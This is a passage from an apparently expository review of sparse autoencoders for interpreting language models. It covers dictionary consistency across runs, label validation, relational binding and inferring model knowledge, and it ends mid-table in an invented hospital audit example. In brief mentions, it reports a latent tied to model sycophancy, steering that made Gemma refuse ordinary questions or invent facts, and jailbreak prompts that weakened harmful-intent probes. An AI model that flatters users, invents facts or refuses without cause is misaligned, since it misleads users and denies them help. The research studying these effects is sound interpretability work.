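The earlier example of a parent feature $\mathbf{p}$ and a child feature $\mathbf{c}$, at right angles and of length 1, shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's. For the activation $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, its error is 1 if the parent latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, and the child latent isn't there to make up the difference. In an ordinary dictionary, the child latent is always available, so the parent latent can stay off without increasing the error.

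In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names like "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the general latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue" as well as a latent for female names that fired on both. The results for Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, were similar:

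| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In the earlier comparison with meta-SAEs, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in a Matryoshka dictionary's decoder directions, compared with 55% for a BatchTopK dictionary. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. For many uses, having far fewer gaps in the latents is worth explaining two percentage points less of the activation variance.

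Researchers still have to choose the sizes and their weights in the loss. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, the language model's predictions worsened less, but absorption increased. Using three sizes instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions clearly worse. A concept counts as general in such a dictionary if it is useful enough to be among the first 2,048 latents, a cutoff that doesn't correspond to anything in the language model.

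In models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers know which board features to look for, Matryoshka dictionaries weren't clearly better than other types. Their nested training also doesn't make separate runs learn the same latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that useful latents may not recur across runs or sparsity levels, and Song and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries agreed less across seeds than BatchTopK ones.

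### Making separate runs agree

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Datasets have far too many activations for this, so the researchers use k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to condense them into 32,000 cluster centres and average those instead. A relaxed version lets each direction deviate slightly from its average.

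On the image model DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 latents, the relaxed version appeared much more stable across runs than TopK. Matched directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, at 89.3% and 89.5%.

However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Aligned Training* that their separate work traced the stability to a shared k-means starting point rather than to the constraint. Fel and colleagues' published code makes this plausible, because it starts each decoder direction at one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order. Runs that use the same centres therefore begin with the same dictionary. A fairer test would compute new centres for every seed and randomise the starting weights. Fel and colleagues also tested only image models, so the figures may not apply to language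 models.

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) extend the Matryoshka loss to every possible cut-off, so each latent has its own place in the order. They prove that, under ideal conditions, this recovers the true features in order from most to least frequent. But the proof assumes that the features permit only one sparse code for each activation, which already determines the features, so the ordering only determines how they are numbered.

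The experiments gave mixed results. On synthetic activations with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordered dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true features, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK dictionary, but agreement between seeds rose only from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, the order of matched latents had a correlation of almost 0.8 between seeds. But only the early latents agreed well, and the average similarity of directions was lower than for Matryoshka dictionaries. Reconstruction was also slightly worse.

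Wang and colleagues also trained ordered dictionaries for Pythia 70M from the same seed but on different text. The order of the latents agreed almost perfectly, and matched directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the later latents had barely moved from their random starting values, so much of this agreement came from the shared seed. When they stitched latents from an ordered dictionary of 65,536 into one of 4,096, only 34% lowered the error, compared with 74% for BatchTopK. The smaller ordered dictionary may have been more complete, but the result could also be explained if many latents in the larger one were poorly trained too.

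Changing the training text can help too. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) uses text generated by the language model being studied, on the theory that unfamiliar text makes autoencoders less stable. Dictionaries trained this way agreed more across seeds than those trained on instructions or a mixture of datasets. Text from the same model also worked better than text from another model in the same family. But runs shared 71% of their latents for Pythia 1.4B and only 29% for Pythia 2.8B, so familiar text alone doesn't ensure agreement. Model-generated text may also be a poor choice for finding rare concepts, because it might seldom mention them.

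Brzozowski and Chung set the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to 1, without fixing an order or a set of allowed directions. If there are no biases, a latent that reconstructs an activation alone and without error must have an inner product of 1. In ordinary dictionaries, many latents have an inner product near zero, and these tend to have no close counterpart in other runs. With the constraint, dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia 160M reconstructed activations better and had almost no dead latents. Directions from different seeds also agreed more in the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries tested. Part of that gain may come from having fewer dead latents, which rarely match any latent from another seed.

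*Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a search for a good sparse code for each activation, on the hypothesis that inaccurate codes make training runs diverge. With this change, both dictionaries and codes agreed more across seeds, in vision and language models. This fits Nelson and colleagues' finding that encoders cause much of the disagreement between codes. Searching for every code requires more computation than a single pass through an encoder.

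### Agreement by convention and agreement by discovery

Runs can agree because the activations favour particular units, or because the method makes the same arbitrary choice every time. For example, two runs on the same data with the same seed agree perfectly, but their agreement is not evidence about the model. Shared cluster centres and a fixed order can have the same effect, though less obviously.

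Principal component analysis can give the same directions on every run without finding the features a model represents. Suppose a model represents two equally common features, one at a time and at strength 1, along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the analysis measures variation from zero, the direction that captures the most variation is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the features. The second direction, at right angles to the first, is (0.45, −0.89). Every run gives these two directions, apart from their signs, but neither is a feature. The answer is unique because the analysis requires its directions to be at right angles, and the model's features aren't.

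Conventions probably have the most influence on latents like the unstable ones Gerasimov and colleagues studied, where runs largely agreed on a region of activation space but divided it differently. A rule for choosing axes could make all those latents reappear across runs without adding any evidence about the model. Wang and colleagues warn that imposing the wrong order can suppress other equally valid descriptions.

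A researcher can test whether a latent depends on how the dictionary was built by changing the cluster centres, the order and the type of autoencoder. If the latent still appears, no single one of those choices explains it. This is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, but it doesn't show that the model uses the latent, because most autoencoders are trained for sparse reconstruction and may share the same faults.

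Evidence that a model uses a dictionary's directions has to come from the model itself. Fel and colleagues compared decoder directions with the weights of an image classifier's final layer, which the classifier certainly uses. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for an image transformer, the average alignment between each class's weights and the closest decoder direction was 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal version and 0.29 for TopK. Some of this advantage may be built in, because an average of activations from one class is likely to lie near the direction that the classifier uses for that class. Still, this method compares the dictionary with something outside the autoencoder, which measuring agreement between runs does not do.

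A dictionary chosen by convention can still be useful, because sharing it lets researchers compare results and reuse labels. Navigators similarly use the Greenwich meridian to compare longitudes, although nothing in the Earth marks it as zero. The table therefore includes repeatability as one of several purposes.

| Purpose | Suitable choice | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replace activations while preserving the model's predictions | BatchTopK or TopK if L0 must be below 100; most types above that | Accurate reconstruction doesn't validate individual latents |
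| Browse for unexpected concepts | A wide dictionary with a fairly low L0, which often makes labels easier | Absorption and mixed features behind convincing labels |
| Detect a general concept | Matryoshka at an L0 of 40 to 200, compared with a linear probe | Narrow inner dictionaries can mix correlated features |
| Change one concept without disturbing others | Matryoshka at moderate L0, or other types at higher L0 | The best choice varies with the test and the model |
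| Look for a rare concept | The widest dictionary that can be trained well | Rare latents are the least repeatable, and a missing latent doesn't prove absence |
| Get a concise, readable list | The shortest description at a stated accuracy | The answer changes with the accuracy and the coding scheme |
| Compare results between research groups | One shared dictionary, or latents pooled from several seeds | Agreement may come from the shared choice |

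## From labelled latents to facts

A dictionary could be unique, complete and atomic and still not be a list of facts, because a concept such as "Paris" can't be true or false in the way that "Paris is in France" can. Suppose the dictionary has correctly labelled latents for Paris and France, and both fire on a sentence. The sentence might state that Paris is in France, deny it, ask whether it is true, or describe a drive from Paris to the south of France. The same two latents would fire in each case.

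To get from a labelled latent to a claim about what a model knows, a researcher has to test the label, find out how the model joins concepts into a relation, and then show that the model treats that relation as true and uses it.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that identifying concepts isn't enough to understand an AI system. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A fuller account would identify the whole proposition and the system's attitude to it. For example, a system might believe that an earthquake has happened, suppose it for the sake of argument, give it a probability of 25%, or have an earthquake as a goal.

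Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which one system records another's attitudes by examining its computations. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the goal of making that move. A sparse autoencoder applied to the same system might list "chess", "queen" and "winning". Those entries fit both the judgement that the move would win and the judgement that it would lose.

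No log could list everything a system believes, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes active at a given moment. In a neural network, active attitudes are in the activations, while inactive beliefs are in the weights. A person can believe that Paris is the capital of France while asleep, and a model can store the same fact while it processes a recipe. A sparse autoencoder reads only activations, so it can't find a fact that the model doesn't use or recall on the texts a researcher has chosen.

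Many people doubt that language models have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining attitudes broadly enough that they don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target. The informal criterion for knowledge in the diamond example doesn't require a mind either.

Chalmers takes two tests from philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something. The information test is whether the state occurs when the thing is present. The use test is whether the state leads to further processing and behaviour that concern the thing. A label based on the passages where a latent fires is evidence only for the information test. To apply the use test, a researcher has to change the latent's value and see what the model does.

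The paper is a rough draft and doesn't give a method for building a thought log. Chalmers considers sparse autoencoders a promising start because they find concepts that nobody specified in advance, but he rules out a separate latent for every proposition. With 10,000 places, the relation "is in" alone would need about 100 million latents, one for each possible pair, which is roughly three times the number in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

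Some latents may not stand for concepts either. Chalmers points to one in that dictionary that fires when the model is being sycophantic. A model, like a person, can flatter someone without representing flattery, so the latent might reflect a trait of the model rather than a concept it is representing, and the label "sycophancy" doesn't distinguish the two.

### Whether the label describes something the model learned

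An automatic label can be accurate even if the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents, then used each explanation to judge whether the latent fires on the marked tokens in a passage.

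For the largest model, the explanations scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained network. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. This suggests that random networks score well because they still give each token a consistent vector, which a latent can learn to detect. A label such as "fires on the word 'however'" would then be correct even in a random network.

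Most latents from the random networks responded to only one or a few different tokens. In the trained networks, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better in small models. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that autoencoders miss what a trained model has learned. But an inventory can have a high average score even if it consists mainly of words. Repeating the procedure on a random network shows how much of the score depends on the network having learned anything. The stability test of Gerasimov and colleagues did distinguish trained networks from random ones.

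A label can also describe only a small part of a latent's behaviour. Anthropic's best-known latent for Claude 3 Sonnet is named after the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations nearly all occur on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on references to other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that the bridge is irrelevant to the text most of the time the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model. That is a reasonable defence of the name, but if we counted every activation above zero, we would still list the bridge for many texts that don't mention it.

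Their tests of another latent show how to check a label more thoroughly. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, which suggested "typos", "typos in code" or "errors in Python". It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on typos in English prose, but it did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. Of the labels considered, only "errors in code" fitted all these results, although the latent may not cover every kind of error.

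### How concepts combine into a relation

Even with correct labels, a list of active concepts doesn't show how the concepts relate. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that if a model represents a scene by adding its feature directions for "duck" and "capybara", it has the same activation for a duck sitting on a capybara as for a capybara sitting on a duck.

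One solution is to transform each concept according to its role before adding. For a pair $(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y})$ and two fixed matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$, the representation is

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{y}$$

Suppose "duck" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "capybara" is (0, 1, 0, 0). We apply the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ to the animal on top, which leaves its vector unchanged. We apply $\mathbf{B}$ to the animal below, which moves the first two entries of its vector to the last two places. Adding the results gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for a duck on a capybara and (0, 1, 1, 0) for a capybara on a duck.

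A sparse autoencoder trained on such activations would probably learn four latents for the two animals, one for each animal in each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Both "duck" latents fire only on texts about ducks, so an automatic labeller might call them both "ducks" and omit which animal is on top. In this example their directions are at right angles, so cosine similarity would not show that they are related.

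Echo features also complicate interventions. Suppose a layer uses one direction for toxicity in the current word and another for toxicity in the previous word. A probe might detect toxic text through the previous-word direction, while the model's next word depends mainly on the current-word direction. Removing the probe's direction would then have little effect, even though the probe worked well and the model does use information about toxicity.

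If one vector has to hold several facts, roles alone are not enough to show which concepts belong together. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" and "Paris is in Italy and Rome is in France" would give the same sum, because both put Paris and Rome in the role of city and France and Italy in the role of country. Transformers can avoid this because they keep a separate vector for each token, but then the fact may not be in any one of them.

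Experiments by Feng and Steinhardt, which Wattenberg and Viégas describe, suggest that some language models link tokens to each other using something like an identification number. Part of each token's activation acts as a tag, and two tokens belong together if their tags are similar. In a text where Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Peru, the activations at "Greg" and "Italy" would share one tag, and those at "Anna" and "Peru" would share another.

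The tags could be almost random from one text to the next, as long as they differ within a text. A latent that responded to a particular tag would then fire on unrelated people and places, so its label would be meaningless. The match between two tokens' tags encodes the relation, so no list of latents for a single token contains it.

In later work, Feng and colleagues built a method that reads such relations. One probe finds names, another finds countries and a third matches the names with the countries. The method then outputs a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers suggests combining this kind of method with sparse autoencoders, which would supply the concepts. So far, though, researchers have to choose the relation and the types of concept in advance, so the method can't find kinds of fact they didn't think to look for.

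A model could also give every pair of concepts its own direction. Many of these pairs would be too rare for a dictionary to learn, even if both concepts were common. Wattenberg and Viégas call this undetected content "dark matter". They describe their arguments as conjectural, and the evidence that real networks give pairs their own directions is mixed. The evidence for tags is better, and tags are enough to show that a correct reading of each token's latents can leave out the relation between them.

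### Separating a city's country from its continent

A model often has to supply part of a fact that the prompt leaves out, such as "France" after "Paris is a city in the country of". A latent labelled "France" that fires on "Paris" might encode that Paris is in France, or it might respond to French topics in general. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with RAVEL, the test described earlier that swaps in values from another city.

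Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, did this for countries and continents. They used 40 cities that GPT-2 could place correctly in both. Replacing the right latents for Toronto with Tokyo's values should make the model put Toronto in Japan but still in North America. A trained mask selected which latents to replace, and the score was the average accuracy of the country and continent answers. They tested four public dictionaries, along with individual neurons and distributed alignment search, a method that uses labelled examples to learn which directions to replace.

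These are the results at layer 1 when the aim was to change the country and keep the continent:

| What the researchers replaced | Country correct | Continent correct | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| OpenAI's dictionary (TopK) | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Apollo's second dictionary | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo's first dictionary | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom's dictionary (ReLU with L1) | 49% | 36% | 43% |
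| Learned directions | 94% | 93% | 94% |

The best dictionary's average score of 73% is little evidence that its latents separate country from continent, because replacing the entire activation could score just as well. That would change the country every time. It would also change the continent, but the continent answer would still count as correct whenever the two cities are on the same continent. If 46% of the pairs share a continent, replacing everything averages 73%. The mask for neurons came close to doing this, since it replaced 89% of them.

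The learned directions show that the information is separable in GPT-2, so the failure lies with the dictionaries. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because training and testing used the same 40 cities and the learned directions could have fitted those cities in particular. Poor reconstruction also explains part of Bloom's low score. Even with no values changed, GPT-2 gave only 56% of the correct answers when it ran on that dictionary's reconstructions.

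At layer 5, OpenAI's dictionary scored 70%, neurons 73% and the learned directions 94%. The experiment covers one small model and four early dictionaries. Newer dictionaries may do better, especially at the high L0 that gave the best RAVEL scores in later tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Even a dictionary with convincing labels for countries and continents still needs this test before anyone uses it to say which country or continent the model represents a city as being in.

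### Whether the model treats the content as true

A model can represent a proposition without accepting it. It has to represent "Paris is in Italy" to some extent to reject it. A latent that fires on both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" might respond to the topic, or it might show that the model recalls the true location in both cases. Researchers therefore need to compare statements, denials and suppositions, but the results are hard to interpret if the model already has information about the subject.

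Artificial worlds avoid this difficulty because the text is the only source of information. Chalmers describes a study in which researchers trained a network on moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they altered the activations to change a probe's reading from black to white, the network's moves suited a white piece on that square. This is strong evidence that the network uses the altered state as the state of the board, which a correlation between activations and the board couldn't have shown.

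The evidence is less clear for facts a language model learned in training. In another study Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues found which layers of a model were most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then edited one layer so that the model completed the sentence with "Rome". The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change affected more than one sentence. But a prompt about a tower in Rome did not produce the name "Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would make the inference in both directions, so the edit probably changed a set of associations rather than a single belief.

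Some latents behave as if they stood for a proposition. Templeton and colleagues found one that fires on the names of functions that perform addition. It even fired on a function that only called another function, if that other function added its inputs. When the researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet code that multiplies 1 by 2 and forced this latent to five times its maximum activation, the model output 3 and an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

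The latent for errors in code has a similar effect. Setting it to a high value made the model produce an error message for correct code, and setting it to a negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. In these cases the label can be a full statement, such as "this function adds its inputs" or "this code contains an error", because its subject is the code in the prompt. The model's answers change as if that statement were true or false. A fact about two named things, such as Paris and France, would need its own latent or some form of binding.

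### Whether the model uses it

How strongly a latent activates is a poor guide to its importance. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They measured how much each latent contributed to the answer "sad" rather than "happy". Of the two most important latents, one responded to a need to be alone and the other to sadness. The most active latents included one for the word "alone" and one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", which did little to explain the answer. A list sorted by activation would have placed these latents for the sentence's wording above those for the model's inference about John.

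Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how latents affect whether a model answers at all. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. For each latent, they took the share of known names on which it fired and subtracted the share of unknown names on which it fired. A latent that fired on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. They chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so that it had to work for all of them. They found a latent for unknown names in the same way, with the signs reversed.

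The latent for known names fired on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while the latent for unknown names fired on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men". Adding the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and in one example it also refused a question about a famous player. Preventing the model from writing anything along this direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown.

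A likely mechanism involves certain parts of the model, called attention heads, that move facts from a name's position to where the model writes its answer. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names, so the latent seems to help control whether the model retrieves facts.

This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B uses the directions, although the researchers had to add vectors about twice as long as the activation, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It is less clear what the latents represent. Names about which a model can give several correct facts usually appeared often in its training data, so the latents might respond to how familiar a name is rather than to whether facts about it are available. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-name latent, which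 fits both explanations. Either way, the latents give no information about where LeBron James was born.

A second latent, from an earlier Gemma chat model, shows that one label can cover both a topic and an attitude. Just before the model answered, this latent was more active if the answer was going to be wrong. It separated wrong answers from correct ones with a score of 73, where guessing would give 50. In ordinary text, it fires on reports of missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. "Unknown" is an accurate label for both uses, but only the first concerns the model's own uncertainty. To tell which use applies, a person reading the inventory would have to know whether the latent fired on a news report or just before an answer.

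### Why a missing latent is weak evidence of ignorance

A model may have learned something even if the dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in a dictionary of 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so they found none for about 13.

Some of the 13 boroughs may have had latents that the search missed. For each borough, the researchers gave the model a text ending in its name, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had a language model explain them. A borough counted as found only if a person judged that one of the explanations specifically indicated it. The search would have missed a borough's latent if it ranked sixth or lower, or if its explanation was too general.

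In other cases, the dictionary may have represented a borough with several broader latents, or the borough may have been too rare to get its own latent. Absorption can also stop a general latent from activating where its concept is present. The dictionary covered one middle layer, so it could also have missed information that the model retrieves in other layers. And if the model stores a fact in its weights but doesn't retrieve it while processing the text, no dictionary of activations will show it.

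The borough figures suggest, roughly, that a missing latent is only weak evidence that a model doesn't know a concept. If the model knows the concept, the chance of finding no latent for it is about 40%, and if it doesn't, the chance is close to 100%. Finding none therefore multiplies the odds that the model doesn't know the concept by only about 2.5. Someone who was 90% sure that the model knew the concept should still be about 78% sure after finding none.

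The evidence is stronger for common concepts, because a large dictionary nearly always has latents for them. Researchers can estimate the chance of a miss by checking whether the dictionary has latents for other concepts that are about as frequent in the text and that the model can demonstrably answer questions about. For a borough, they can also question the model directly. Neither check works for a kind of tampering that nobody has recognised, because its frequency is unknown and the researchers are trying to verify the model's own answers.

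## Which claims about a model's knowledge survive a change of dictionary

Two dictionaries for the same activations usually give two different feature inventories. That may suggest that there is no fact about what the model knows, only about what a particular dictionary contains. In steps, the argument is:

1. A model knows whatever the best explanation of its predictions includes.
2. Several dictionaries explain the predictions about equally well.
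3. Explanations that use different dictionaries include different things.
4. So there is no unique list of what the model knows.

The first premise is the Alignment Research Center's proposal for the diamond in the vault, read as a definition. The other two generalise from the experiments with different widths and seeds. The conclusion follows only if "includes" means the same thing in the first and third premises, and it probably doesn't. In the third premise, an explanation includes something if the dictionary has a latent for it. The first premise is plausible only if an explanation can also include a fact through several latents together, or through how the model uses them.

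### Knowledge without a latent

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) gives reasons for the broader reading. The hypothesis is that a large enough catalogue of features, each with its own direction and a meaning people can understand, would describe everything a model computes. Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions but doubts that they represent everything this way.

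His main argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A spreadsheet cell represents a number explicitly, because one part of the system stands for it. A chess player might also have an explicit rule for how knights move, but the player needs some way to apply it. If applying every rule required looking up another rule, the chain would never end. So at some level the player must be able to make the move without looking up a rule, and that knowledge is tacit.

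The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and found that the first led to better positions. The program in some sense knows that the first move is better, but the reasons may not be stored in any part smaller than the whole system. This example shows that a system can know something without an explicit entry for it, but not how much of a language model's knowledge is like that. Lewis Smith himself would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

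In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong outright. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to explain how the feature understands the concept. He answers that a feature gets its meaning from how the network uses it. In small models, he had found latents that encoded whether a noun was singular or plural in certain sentences, although the examples that activated them most strongly in the full dataset suggested something more specific. Directions in two dictionaries could therefore have different labels even if the model uses them in the same way.

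One reader objected that current methods can't distinguish a model that lacks a feature from one that has a feature people can't interpret. Lewis Smith replied that a mechanism that has a clear function but doesn't break down into single directions would count against the hypothesis, citing the circular representation of the days of the week as an example.

### Whether the explanations are equally good

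The second premise is plausible if "equally well" refers to an average over ordinary text, but such an average can hide large gaps in a dictionary. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Bushnaq warns that a dictionary could capture only 50% or even 10% of a model's features and still raise the prediction loss by only a fraction of a unit. The usual percentage makes the damage look smaller still. If replacing an activation with zeros raises the loss from 3 to 13, a dictionary that recovers 98% of the difference leaves the loss at 3.2. Whether an increase of 0.2 is large depends on the starting loss, and Bushnaq notes that going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0.

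A dictionary can miss a single fact without visibly changing the average loss. If a fact matters on one token in a million, and missing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same score to three decimal places even if only one of them captures the fact.

Supporters of two positions expect the second premise to fail eventually. On the atomic view of Peng and colleagues, current dictionaries look equally good only because they have too few latents or allow too few to be active, and one efficient dictionary would be better than its rivals. On the consistency-first view, disagreement between runs is largely a fault that better training can correct. Song and colleagues argue that researchers should get runs to agree before asking whether latents are atomic or the list is complete. They point out that researchers who use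 a latent to steer a model or remove a bias already assume that the latent is well defined. Agreement also matters if a company trains a dictionary on private data and publishes only the latents and their explanations, because outsiders can't check these against the data.

A researcher can check a particular claim without choosing between these views. The result depends on whether the dictionaries explain the model equally well on the inputs the claim is about, which the researcher can measure.

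### Three ways for two lists to differ

Two lists can differ in at least three ways, and only one of them is a difference in content. The third premise treats all of them as differences in content.

| Difference | Example | Do the lists disagree about content? |
|---|---|---|
| Finer vocabulary | One latent for weekdays, or one for each day | No, if the narrow latents together cover the broad one |
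| Different axes | A latent for June, or one for late June and early July | No, once someone has worked out the translation |
| Omission | One dictionary captures "make sure" and the other doesn't | Yes |

When feature absorption makes a dictionary seem to leave out information, another latent usually carries it, as with "short". Someone who compared only the labels of two dictionaries would wrongly conclude that they capture different information.

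People who think the units are geometric objects, such as the curves and surfaces that Bhalla and colleagues studied, can easily accept the table's first two rows as different ways of covering the same shape. They would still need to explain the third row.

Omission is easy to test for in one direction. Take a latent in dictionary A with encoder direction $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$, and run its encoder on dictionary B's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_B$ instead of the real activation $\mathbf{x}$. Before the activation function, the result changes by

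$$(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b) - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}_B + b) = \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_B)$$

Only the part of B's error along $\mathbf{w}$ matters. If the latent is 1.2 on the real activation and this part of the error is 0.1, the latent is 1.1 on B's reconstruction, so B has kept the information. If this part is 0.9, the latent falls to 0.3 and most of the information is gone. The test needs no labels and works on individual inputs. But a latent that passes may correspond to a combination of dozens of latents in B that nobody could recognise from their labels, and a latent that fails may have been responding to something the model never uses.

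Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found evidence that a dictionary can omit information present in a model's activations. They trained linear probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using either the model's activations or a dictionary's reconstructions of them. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe). On new prompts like those in training, using reconstructions lowered the score by only 0.002. On prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training, it lowered the score by 0.048. The researchers conclude that reconstruction discards relevant information, though testing only on familiar prompts would barely have revealed the loss.

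### What temperature scales have in common with dictionaries

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that several interpretations of what a person means and believes could fit all the evidence equally well. He didn't find this alarming, and compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers describe the same facts.

Comparing Celsius and Fahrenheit helps separate facts about temperature from facts about the scale. "Today is warmer than yesterday" and "the temperature rose twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday" are each true on both scales or on neither. But whether "today is twice as warm as yesterday" is true depends partly on where the scale's zero is. If yesterday was 10 degrees Celsius and today is 20, the statement is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50 and 68.

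A claim that a model's activations differ between notes about pregnant patients and notes about other patients doesn't depend on a dictionary. Claims about order, such as which of two texts is set later, can also survive a change of dictionary, as they did for continuous concepts. But a claim that the model has three features for pregnancy depends on how the dictionary divides the concept, just as a claim that one day is twice as warm as another depends on the temperature scale.

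The comparison with temperature scales fails in three ways. Researchers have to estimate a translation between dictionaries from data, and it is only approximate, whereas an exact formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Dictionaries also leave things out, while both temperature scales cover the full range of temperatures. Finally, Davidson was concerned with interpretations that fit *all* the evidence, but two dictionaries normally fit only the activations from one body of text, so a new text or an experiment on the model may favour one of them.

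The argument from plurality is therefore a good reason to doubt that there is a unique list of latents, but it doesn't show that every claim about a model's knowledge depends on the dictionary.

### Testing one claim across dictionaries

A researcher can test whether a claim depends on the dictionary by changing the dictionary and recording what stays the same. The following example and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses a language model to suggest medicines from patients' notes. An auditor claims that the model represents whether a patient is pregnant, even if the note doesn't use the word, and uses this information when it advises against ibuprofen.

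The auditor first states the claim without mentioning latents, and collects labelled notes before looking at any dictionary. Some notes contain the word "pregnant", some include the number of weeks or an antenatal visit, and others are less direct, such as "baby due in May". The auditor also collects notes that a poor test could wrongly count as showing a current pregnancy, such as notes about a past pregnancy or a patient's pregnant sister.

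Next, the auditor trains nine dictionaries, using three random seeds at each of three widths. In each dictionary, the auditor finds the main latents for pregnancy and measures their recall on each type of note, as in the test for absorption.

The next step is to compare the subspaces that these latents span. Take $k$ latents from each of two dictionaries, and let the columns of $\mathbf{U}_A$ and $\mathbf{U}_B$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same spaces as the latents. The overlap is

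$$\frac{1}{k}\,\|\mathbf{U}_A^{\top}\mathbf{U}_B\|_F^2$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$, when squared, mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For random subspaces of $n$-dimensional activations it is $k/n$ on average, or 0.002 for four latents and 2,000 dimensions.

The auditor then trains a linear probe for pregnancy on real activations and tests it on each dictionary's reconstructions. Finally, for each note about a pregnant patient, the auditor replaces the part of the model's activation that lies in the latents' subspace with the corresponding part from a similar note about a patient who isn't pregnant. As a control, the auditor does the same with random subspaces, changing the activations by the same amount.

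| Test (invented results) | Across the nine dictionaries |
|---|---|
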